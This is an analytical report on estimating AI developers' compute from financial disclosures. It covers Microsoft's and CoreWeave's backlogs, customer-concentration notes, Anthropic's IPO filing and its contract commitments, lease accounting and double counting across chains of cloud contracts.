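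Microsoft reports a single figure for remaining performance obligations (RPO) across all its commercial customers. The figure was $392 billion at the end of September 2025 (*Earnings Release FY26 Q1*), $627 billion at the end of March 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), and $677 billion at the end of September 2026 (*FY27 Q1* release).

Most of the jump in the first six months came from one customer. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Directions on Microsoft (2025) points out that the September 2025 figures did not include it. OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's RPO, according to StatementDog's summary of the January 2026 earnings call, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That share of the March total is about $280 billion, which would be the new commitment plus some $30 billion of older ones. Microsoft's highlights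 for September 2026 give no split by customer, but if OpenAI's part had stayed at about $280 billion, its share would have fallen to roughly 41 per cent.

OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. At that pace, OpenAI would take nearly twelve years to use up its $280 billion in contracts with Microsoft. At the following quarter's pace, about $40 billion a year, it would take seven. Both estimates are too low, because some of the money is a share of OpenAI's revenue and doesn't pay for cloud services.

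CoreWeave's backlog grew even faster, from $55.6 billion in September 2025 (Business Wire, 2025) to $132.5 billion a year later. But its "revenue backlog" includes more than RPO. CoreWeave (2026) defines it as RPO plus other revenue it expects under committed contracts, all on condition that it delivers the capacity and keeps it available. In AllMind's *Q3 2025 CoreWeave Inc Earnings Call* (2025), CoreWeave's management reports just over $55 billion of backlog and $50 billion of RPO, so the backlog was about a tenth larger. Comparing the backlog directly with Microsoft's RPO therefore makes CoreWeave's total look slightly too large.

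Reading backlog as installed capacity is the more serious mistake. CoreWeave earned $3.66 billion between July and September 2026, so its backlog equalled nine years of revenue at that rate. Delivering it all over five years, a typical contract length, would bring in $26.5 billion a year, almost twice the current rate, so much of the capacity customers had signed for wasn't running yet. Similarly, only 1.7 of the 4.6 gigawatts of power CoreWeave had secured were in operation.

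### Customers above a tenth of revenue

US accounting rules also require a company to disclose how much revenue it gets from any customer that accounts for at least 10 per cent of the total, though it doesn't have to name the customer. Any customer not covered by these customer-concentration notes therefore accounts for less than 10 per cent.

CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave's filing showed that one customer accounted for 45 per cent of revenue and another for 20 per cent, with no other customer above 10 per cent.

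| Customer | Share of revenue | Payment in the quarter | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, almost certainly Microsoft | 45% | $900 million | $3.6 billion |
| Second, almost certainly OpenAI | 20% | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| Any other customer | at most 10% | at most $200 million | at most $800 million |

The names of both customers are inferred. The largest is probably Microsoft, since it made up 72 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and Microsoft had long been the company's dominant customer. To identify the second, Epoch AI relies on CoreWeave's next quarterly filing, which highlighted OpenAI, with $22 billion of contracts signed in 2025, and Meta.

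Epoch AI's ceiling for Meta comes from the last row. Meta's contract is worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year once everything is running. If Meta wasn't one of the top two, it was paying at most about a third of that:

$0.8 billion ÷ $2.3 billion ≈ 35%

This ceiling applies to the quarter's average, and Meta's use under a new contract could be well above that average by the end of the quarter. At the full rate, Meta would pay about $192 million a month, so it could have paid nothing in January and February, started at the full rate on 1 March, and still stayed under $200 million for the quarter. The calculation therefore doesn't show how much Meta was renting at the end of March. It is much better evidence about the end of 2025, which is what Epoch AI needed it for, because Meta can't have started the quarter above the quarter's average unless it cut its use after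 New Year.

The identity of the second customer matters more. If that customer were Meta, it would have been paying $1.6 billion a year, about 70 per cent of the full rate, and the $800 million ceiling would apply to OpenAI instead. The filing doesn't rule this out, but it seems unlikely, since OpenAI's contracts were larger and CoreWeave's chief executive had said Meta's capacity would come online during 2026.

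A customer's share of a supplier's revenue can fall sharply even when its spending barely changes. Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue fell from 72 to 45 per cent because other customers spent more. Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $3.7 billion of its $5.1 billion revenue in 2025, and was paying at a rate of $3.6 billion a year in early 2026. None of the customers behind the remaining 35 per cent accounted for more than a tenth of revenue, so there must have been at least four of them.

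OpenAI has since passed the 10 per cent mark at Microsoft, a far bigger company, accounting for almost 11 per cent of its $92.3 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this $10 billion was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising. OpenAI didn't pay all of it in cash during the quarter. It owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, so it had paid roughly $8.8 billion if all its bills passed through that account. A change in unpaid bills alone can therefore make a developer's cash payments differ from its supplier's revenue by more than a tenth.

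### Nvidia's indirect customer

Nvidia sells few chips directly to AI developers that rent compute, so they don't normally appear in its customer-concentration notes. The exception is an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, that Nvidia described in its annual report as contributing meaningfully to its revenue by renting compute from Nvidia's customers.

The statement is good evidence that cloud companies bought many chips to serve one renter, and that Nvidia thought its dependence on that renter was worth disclosing to investors. It doesn't show that OpenAI accounted for 10 per cent of sales, because the rule on large customers covers only direct customers.

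A rough calculation suggests that 10 per cent is nonetheless plausible. OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. At Epoch AI's round figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, its suppliers would have spent about $34 billion to equip that capacity. A tenth of Nvidia's revenue was a little over $20 billion, so OpenAI would have exceeded 10 per cent if Nvidia received about two-thirds of the $34 billion. It could well have, since it makes most of the expensive parts. But some of the added capacity may have been machines that OpenAI's suppliers bought earlier for other customers, in which case the sales belong to a previous year.

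Nvidia's statement also does not show which cloud companies were involved, how many chips they bought, or how much compute Anthropic rented. Anthropic gets much of its compute from Trainium chips and TPUs, which would not affect Nvidia's revenue.

### Anthropic's contracts, seen from the other side

Before Anthropic's own accounts became public, analysts had to assemble its commitments from other companies' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, is a detailed attempt from the summer of 2026. A text search of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database found 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July. Most came from investment funds that held a stake, and only a few concerned compute.

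SpaceX's prospectus stated the monthly price, end date and notice period of its contract. The other suppliers disclosed much less.

| Supplier | What was public | Where Anthropic's name appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Reported deal for up to 1 million TPUs and over 1 gigawatt | Not beside any amount in Google's filings, only within a total cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Amazon | Reported Trainium deal worth nearly $100 billion | In a filing that mentions an "amended commercial arrangement" but gives no size |
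| Broadcom | Guarantee of $29 billion of debt for a company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic | In a press release; the filing has "a customer" |
| CoreWeave | Multi-year deal reported at $6.8 billion | In a press release, but in none of CoreWeave's filings up to July |
| TeraWulf | Twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky | In the filing |

The Broadcom entry shows how the matching works. Broadcom's filing described a guarantee for an unnamed customer, but its press release on the same financing, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, named Anthropic. Together, the two documents identify Anthropic as the customer and show that roughly $35 billion of debt financed the chips.

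Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, are the least visible in suppliers' accounts, because both companies are so big that they can include even Anthropic's spending in their totals without naming it. A small supplier such as TeraWulf, however, has to describe a contract that dominates its business. Searching the accounts for Anthropic's name therefore finds its minor suppliers more easily than its main ones, and a list built this way misrepresents where its compute comes from.

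The entries can't be added together either, because they measure different things. Amazon's $100 billion is the value of a long commercial relationship, Broadcom's $29 billion is a promise to cover another party's debt, and TeraWulf's 401 megawatts is the power capacity of a building. Some of the leased TPUs could end up in that building, and a sum would then count them twice, once as debt and once as megawatts. TeraWulf is due to deliver the site in late 2027 and early 2028, so it doesn't count toward the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

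These documents are more useful for working out who owns the chips. The financing company owns the TPUs that Broadcom's guarantee supports, so those TPUs count as contracted compute. The Kentucky lease does not settle who owns the chips, because Anthropic could fill the building with its own, which would be self-operated, or with leased ones.

Amazon's accounts are harder to interpret because Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. It had put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes by the end of 2025. It also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic could in principle borrow from Amazon to pay Amazon for compute, so a large contract between them is weaker evidence of what Anthropic can afford than the same contract with an unconnected supplier.

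### Bills for more than chips

Suppliers rarely report AI chips separately from everything else they sell. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that Microsoft told analysts its September 2025 backlog covered "numerous products". The 55 per cent of the backlog that did not come from OpenAI included office software and ordinary databases along with AI compute, so nobody can use it to estimate how much compute other AI developers rent.

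Even Microsoft's OpenAI figure, $10 billion for the quarter, combines cloud services with a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft did not say how much came from each. TechCrunch puts that share at 20 per cent, though neither company has confirmed it, and the April 2026 agreement caps the payments. If OpenAI earned $10 billion in the quarter and the full 20 per cent applied, $2 billion of Microsoft's figure would be revenue share and the other $8 billion would be cloud services.

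Earlier figures show why it matters to separate revenue share from cloud spending. According to capefearadvisors, OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 had close to half of its $34 billion in costs, or about $17 billion, going to Microsoft. That exceeds OpenAI's entire reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, even though it also rented from other companies. A revenue share of one fifth of its $13.07 billion revenue would be $2.6 billion. Subtracting that from the Microsoft total leaves a little over $14 billion for Microsoft's cloud services, and about $2 billion of the cloud bill for other suppliers. The two sets of figures are then consistent with each other, though "close to half" is too imprecise to establish the exact split.

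Converting what remains into chips requires a price. There are 2,190 hours in a quarter, so for the hypothetical $8 billion:

$8 billion ÷ ($1.50 × 2,190) ≈ 2.4 million H100e

$8 billion ÷ ($4.50 × 2,190) ≈ 0.8 million H100e

The lower price is typical of long contracts signed in 2025, and the higher one is roughly what Google agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft are mostly long, which supports the first result. But the bill also includes storage, networking and ordinary processors, which would lower that result.

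Revenue growth has the same ambiguity. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) gives CoreWeave's revenue as $2.58 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was 42 per cent higher, but active power grew by only about 13 per cent, from roughly 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts, so treating revenue growth as compute growth would have overstated it about threefold. *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that the company raised its prices by 25 per cent in July and another 10 per cent later in the quarter, or 37.5 per cent in all.

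The price increases can't explain the whole gap, because customers on long contracts presumably kept their old prices. Capacity that CoreWeave switched on late in the second quarter also earned a full three months' revenue in the third. The short seller Jim Chanos calculated that annual revenue per active megawatt was $9.2 million, down from a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running on 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, or about 920 H100e per megawatt. At that density, Chanos's figure equals $1.14 per H100e-hour. Some of the active power may not have been earning revenue yet, but $1.14 is so far below the prices in new contracts that older contracts probably still covered most of the fleet.

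### Counting the same chip twice

Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and sells computing capacity to OpenAI. If Microsoft uses the rented chips to serve OpenAI, CoreWeave records revenue from Microsoft and Microsoft records revenue from OpenAI for the same chips. Both companies' accounts are correct, but adding the two revenues counts the same compute twice.

In an invented example, a neocloud owns 150,000 H100e. It rents 100,000 to a hyperscaler and 50,000 directly to a developer. The hyperscaler owns another 300,000 and supplies the developer with all 400,000 that it controls. The neocloud charges the hyperscaler $1.50 an hour and the developer $1.60, and the hyperscaler charges the developer $1.70.

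| Contract | H100e | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud to hyperscaler | 100,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Neocloud to developer | 50,000 | $0.7 billion |
| Hyperscaler to developer | 400,000 | $6.0 billion |
| Sum of all three | 550,000 | $8.0 billion |
| What the developer uses and pays for | 450,000 | $6.7 billion |

Adding up the contracts overstates the compute by 22 per cent and the spending by about 20 per cent. It also overstates backlog. If all three contracts ran for five years, the suppliers would start with a combined backlog of $40 billion, although the developer had promised only about $33 billion. A landlord that leased the neocloud its building would add more contracted revenue for the same capacity.

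Counting compute only by owner or only by final user avoids double counting. Counting by owner gives 150,000 for the neocloud and 300,000 for the hyperscaler, a total of 450,000. Counting by final user gives the same total. Mixing the two methods can count the same compute twice, for instance when someone adds CoreWeave's whole fleet to an estimate of everything Microsoft supplies.

The actual overlap is hard to measure because Microsoft doesn't publish where it uses the capacity it rents, but its payments to CoreWeave suggest a possible size. Microsoft was paying CoreWeave about $3.6 billion a year in early 2026, and it received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June. If all the CoreWeave capacity served OpenAI, about 15 per cent of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have been for chips that CoreWeave also counted. Microsoft's other neocloud suppliers would add to the overlap, and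 any rented chips Microsoft kept for its own products or sold to other customers would reduce it.

Chains of contracts also make it hard to tell how much of a supplier's business comes from one developer. OpenAI appears to have provided 20 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue directly in early 2026. Microsoft provided another 45 per cent, and any part of that could have been for OpenAI's use. The share of CoreWeave's business that ultimately depended on OpenAI was therefore between 20 and 65 per cent.

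## What AI developers' own filings reveal

Suppliers' accounts usually combine one developer's payments with other customers'. But a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish its own figures in a prospectus, Form S-1, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SpaceX published its prospectus in May 2026 and Anthropic on 26 October.

Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus contradict each other, largely because they draw on different versions. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, and Reuters reported on a draft in September. The public version in October left several amounts blank, including the company's total commitments. An amendment on 2 November filled in most of them and added third-quarter results.

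Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion from the public. Chip and cloud companies, including Broadcom, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic must now report every quarter, as its listed suppliers do.

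### The compute bill and capital spending

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. The third quarter's $9.9 billion was therefore about three times the first quarter's cost.

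Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's first-half compute bill, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent. Free access to Claude accounts for the rest. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split, so Tom's Hardware worked out these limits from the expense categories in Anthropic's accounts.

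Capital spending was tiny by comparison. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, solo 482 milioni di capex ma 782 miliardi di leasing* puts it at $482 million for the half-year. At Epoch AI's round figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, that amount would equip about 19 megawatts:

$482 million ÷ $26 billion per GW ≈ 0.0185 GW

If all of Anthropic's capital spending had gone to Blackwell hardware, it would have bought about 22,000 H100e, less than 2 per cent of the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates it was using at the end of 2025. The true number is probably lower, since capital spending also covers offices and other equipment. This is strong evidence that Anthropic bought hardly any of its chips outright in that period. It doesn't rule out long leases that resemble purchases, because a lease requires little cash at the start and so mostly doesn't show up in capital spending.

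### How accurate the leaks were

Before Anthropic's filing, estimates of its compute relied on leaked or reported figures. Some of these can now be compared with the filing.

| Figure | Reported earlier | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Commitment to Amazon | More than $100 billion | At least $110 billion |
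| Broadcom equipment leases | $161.2 billion | About $161.2 billion |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) reports that the revenue figure comes from Bloomberg. The earlier Amazon figure comes from SiliconANGLE (2026). The Broadcom figure is a weaker test than the others because Reuters took it from a draft of the same document.

Part of the gap between the leaked and filed compute bills may arise because the leaked figure was for cloud compute, while the filed figure also includes other infrastructure. When estimating the number of chips, an error of this size matters much less than the uncertainty in the price per chip-hour.

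The filing also allows a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024, which assumed that Anthropic was then spending $3.58 billion a year. The bill averaged $4.66 billion a year over the first half of 2025. If spending rose in a straight line from Epoch AI's figure, it would have reached about $5.7 billion a year by the end of June. Spending averaged $8.2 billion a year over the next three months, so Epoch AI's figure is consistent with accelerating spending. But a starting point of $4 billion a year would fit almost as well, and would imply about 12 per cent more compute.

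### The main contracts

The table lists Anthropic's largest named contracts, as Tom's Hardware reported them from the October filing. The Google minimum is instead the higher figure from the November amendment, which Infobae reported in *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
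| Broadcom | TPUs, on equipment leases | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases; some capacity running in 2026, more from 2027 | Only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
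| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed targets or a serious breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After missed milestones or a serious breach; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to lease a building in time |
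| AMD | AMD GPUs | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed commitment | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | $125–150 billion, estimated | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts are take-or-pay, so their amounts are minimums and Anthropic may end up paying more. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, quotes the term for Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". The SpaceX and Nscale amounts are maximums, and Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

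Anthropic may get no compute even from a contract it can't cancel. The Lambda contract depended mostly on a building that Lambda had not yet secured. In the November amendment, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments came with termination rights or depended on conditions such as financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Excluding these leaves roughly $682 billion in firmer commitments.

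### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to over $900 billion. They differ mainly because they come from documents with different dates and include different kinds of commitments.

The lowest figure comes from Reuters and covers six partners in the confidential draft: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. These amounts add up to $518.2 billion, but "at least $518 billion" is too strong because the SpaceX amount was a ceiling. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up 80 per cent of the sum, which matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

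By late October, three of these contracts had grown and there were more partners. Tom's Hardware added up all the contracts with a stated amount and got $782–807 billion. This reconciliation shows how the totals differ, in billions of dollars. The last adjustment is the difference left after the others.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six partners in the confidential draft | 518 |
| Larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google | +53 |
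| Nscale and Lambda | +86 |
| Estimated TPU deliveries from 2028 | +125 to 150 |
| **Named deals in the October filing** | **782 to 807** |
| Take out deals without a fixed commitment (later TPUs and AMD) | −145 to −170 |
| Increase in Google's minimum in November | +7 |
| Everything else | +252 |
| **Total in the November amendment** | **895** |

The November total is higher even though it excludes the later TPUs and AMD, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* points out. About $250 billion of it must come from contracts or increases that aren't in the list of named deals. That amount would be larger if Anthropic counted less than the full ceiling for SpaceX or Nscale.

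Forlini's total of $542–567 billion combines $417 billion of contracts with the estimated TPU deliveries. She dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but it more likely covers contracts signed after that date. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at about $55 billion at the end of 2025, and the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums all start in April 2026 or later.

A later version of the prospectus raised the November total slightly, to $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Deals without fixed dollar commitments could add $150–175 billion. The largest defensible total is therefore over $1 trillion, though it combines signed minimums with Anthropic's own guesses about future deliveries.

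None of these totals measures current compute. Only $69.8 billion was due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the $895.4 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045. Even so, $69.8 billion is about 1.8 times the annualized third-quarter bill, so Anthropic expects its compute to keep growing quickly, unless prices rise a great deal.

### SpaceX as a rival's landlord

SpaceX develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude, and has also become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. Its prospectus disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029. The agreement of May 2026 covered all of Colossus 1, which holds about 276,000 H100e. If the payment bought nothing else, the price would be:

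$1.25 billion ÷ (276,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $6.20 per H100e-hour

Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's payment would cover about 380,000 H100e, so its contract may include part of Colossus 2. SiliconANGLE describes the contract as access to SpaceX's "AI supercomputers", in the plural. Anthropic may also have paid extra for immediately available capacity.

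The two companies signed further deals up to October. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. Three years at that rate total $112 billion, so the $120.5 billion ceiling is close to what Anthropic would pay if the contracts ran to the end of 2029.

Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their contracts on 90 days' notice after March 2027. From then on, Anthropic is committed to only about three months' rent, or $9.3 billion, which is 8 per cent of the ceiling. SpaceX could also use this clause to take the chips back, for instance to train Grok. Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, but their contracts bind them for years.

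The SpaceX contract may explain much of the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter, if Anthropic classes a contract with an early exit as short-term. The contract's initial price alone comes to $3.75 billion a quarter. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TechCrunch linked the weaker margins to smaller cloud providers such as Nscale, but SpaceX seems more likely because Nscale's contract is a long one.

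### When a contract is a lease

A company has to separate leases from purchases of services in its accounts. Under the US standard, ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of a particular asset for a period of time in exchange for payment.

The asset has to be identifiable, such as the servers in one building. Reserving 10 per cent of a data centre's computing capacity doesn't normally qualify, because that share has no fixed physical location. A contract also doesn't qualify if the supplier can swap the machines for others throughout the term and would gain by doing so. The customer must also receive substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset and have the right to decide how and for what purpose to use it.

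Ordinary cloud rental fails these tests because the cloud company can move customers between machines. A dedicated cluster is harder to classify. If Amazon can't practically replace the Trainium chips it has set aside for Anthropic, and Anthropic decides what they run, the cloud contract may contain a lease even if neither company calls it that.

When the supplier makes a leased asset available, the customer records a liability on its balance sheet equal to the present value of the payments it owes. It also records an asset of about the same size for the right to use the equipment. The liability includes guaranteed minimum payments but not charges that depend purely on use. A company may leave leases of a year or less off its balance sheet.

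This example compares contracts that each cost $1 billion a year for five years, with payment at the end of each year and interest at 8 per cent.

| Contract | Total payments | Liability on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay cloud service | $5 billion | None until a payment falls due |
| Lease of particular chips, before delivery | $5 billion | None |
| The same lease, just after delivery | $5 billion | $4.0 billion |

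The developer owes the same money in each case. A balance sheet can therefore leave out most of a developer's commitments to pay for future compute. The notes to the accounts, where companies list these commitments, are much more informative.

Anthropic's filing seems to fit this pattern. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that a table in the amendment lists about $320.0 billion in obligations, of which $313.8 billion are purchase commitments. That leaves only about $6 billion for leases. The three big cloud minimums total $276 billion, so they fit within the purchase commitments. The other $575 billion of the $895.4 billion total is outside the table and presumably consists mostly of leases that have not begun and contracts signed after September. National Law Review also describes the whole $320 billion as purchase commitments, so the $6 billion is uncertain, but most of the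 total is outside the table either way.

Anthropic describes the Broadcom contracts as equipment leases, while the Google and Amazon contracts are commitments to buy services. TecnoAndroid is therefore wrong to describe all $782 billion of named deals as lease obligations.

The first draft of the obligations table separated property leases from leases of infrastructure equipment, which would have helped distinguish buildings from chips. The public version instead divides leases into operating and finance leases. A finance lease closely resembles a purchase, for instance because it lasts for most of the asset's useful life or the payments cover nearly all of its value. Investors can see from this split how the costs will appear in the accounts, but not how much of the rent is for chips.

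### Companies that exist to hold the chips

The owner of leased chips is often a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own particular assets. It borrows most of the purchase price, leases the chips to the developer and repays its lenders from the rent.

One such deal, worth $63 billion, became public on the day of Anthropic's S-1. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report, says that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. This deal is separate from the earlier one with about $35 billion of debt, and larger.

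Lenders have to worry about what happens if Anthropic stops paying, so Broadcom guarantees part of the equipment's value. After a default, the equipment goes up for sale, and Broadcom covers any gap between the sale price and 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding:

Broadcom's payment = 72.5% × amount outstanding − sale price, if that is above zero

Suppose $20 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $10 billion. The guaranteed level is $14.5 billion, so Broadcom pays $4.5 billion and the financiers lose $5.5 billion. If the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the financiers would lose $5 billion. Dina's statement that Broadcom will absorb the losses on the deal is therefore too broad, although Broadcom's maximum exposure is about $43 billion.

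Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. The hold-up theory predicts that in this situation an investor will refuse to pay for equipment without extra protection. A simpler, compatible explanation from Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, is that Broadcom needs such deals to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some of its large customers.

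Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic the rent on other chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement that lets Anthropic issue up to $42 billion of notes to cover the quarterly fees on a Broadcom equipment lease. Broadcom accepts the notes in place of rent, without handing over any cash, and adds interest to the debt every quarter. The annual rate is 9 per cent in normal conditions and 13 per cent in a "breach period" under the contract. A $1 billion note would grow to $1.31 billion after three years at the lower rate.

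Because of these notes, Anthropic's cash payments are an unreliable measure of how much compute it uses. It can use chips for a quarter, record the expense and pay no cash at the time. Adding the $42 billion to Anthropic's lease commitments would also count some rent twice, because Anthropic uses the notes to pay rent that those commitments already include. Readers can't use the exhibits to convert dollars into chips either, because Anthropic blacked out the price per pod, the unit in which it leases TPUs.

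A developer that moves chips into a separate company may still have to include that company's debt in its own accounts. US accounting rules require this if the developer directs the activities that most affect the separate company's results and also stands to bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. Otherwise, the developer reports only its own lease and any guarantee it has given.

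Meta used a similar structure for buildings instead of chips. In October 2025, it formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns 20 per cent. The partners estimated that the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure would cost about $27 billion. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may owe the venture a capped payment that depends on what the campus is then worth.

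The short initial term keeps the reported liability low. At a rent of $1 billion a year and 6 per cent interest, four years of payments have a present value of $3.5 billion, and 16 years of payments $10.1 billion. Meta has to count the later years only if it is reasonably certain to extend the lease, and the guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay.

The two structures look alike in the accounts but differ in who owns the compute. The company that Broadcom backs will own the chips, so Anthropic will be using contracted compute. The Hyperion venture owns the campus, but its $27 billion budget doesn't include servers. If Meta buys the chips it installs there, its AI lab's share of them is parent-supplied compute in a leased building.

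### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic has started to arrange some of its data centres itself instead of buying finished cloud services, through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest, according to Forlini. She describes this as "essentially standing up its own data centers", though Anthropic would own very little of them.

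The $125.2 billion may be part of the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, so adding them could count the same chips twice. Both figures are five-year rents without interest.

The four meanings of ownership give different answers for Anthropic Direct.

| Meaning | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Legal title | The company that leases out the chips; partners or their landlords for the buildings |
| Operational control | Probably mostly Anthropic, with partners managing the sites |
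| Right to use | Anthropic, for five years |
| Risk of loss from idle chips | Anthropic during the lease; afterwards the chips' owner |

The entry on control is an inference. Anthropic has its own software for assigning work to different kinds of chip across its suppliers, and on dedicated machines it should have more freedom to decide what runs. The partners may still be responsible for maintenance, which matters for determining who can switch the machines off.

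Anthropic Direct counts as contracted compute because an outside company owns the chips, but it is close to the boundary. If the chips have a useful life of six years, a five-year lease covers 83 per cent of it. Accountants often treat 75 per cent or more as most of an asset's life, so such a lease would probably be a finance lease. The leasing company would legally own the chips throughout, but they would be nearly worn out or obsolete when it got them back.

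Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026, based on Broadcom's $21 billion of orders. But Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of the year, and Broadcom supplies TPUs on five-year leases, so Anthropic probably leases most of those chips. A count of TPUs by owner should therefore move them from Google's total to that of the leasing companies, not Anthropic's.

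Anthropic expects the programme to make up a growing share of its compute investment, and plans to use it to replace the expensive short-term capacity it bought in 2026. It also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could put their own needs first or learn about its plans from its orders. The leases reduce that risk but make Anthropic heavily dependent on Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees some of the financing and may lend it money for the rent.

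### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed a draft confidentially, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it won't list in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has postponed the listing to 2027.

The capacity figures OpenAI has published don't separate owned from rented chips. The evidence that it rented virtually all of that capacity comes from its suppliers and leaked accounts. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 can't be checked against a filing. Anthropic's leaked bill had only a small error, which is mildly reassuring, but that is one result for a different company.

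It is also unclear how much of the compute in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan, OpenAI would operate itself. CNA describes the plan's costs as shared among OpenAI, the investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. OpenAI's share would fund self-operated compute only if it paid for OpenAI's own chips. It could instead pay for a stake in a company that owns buildings, or for rent to Oracle.

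## What can be seen at individual data centres

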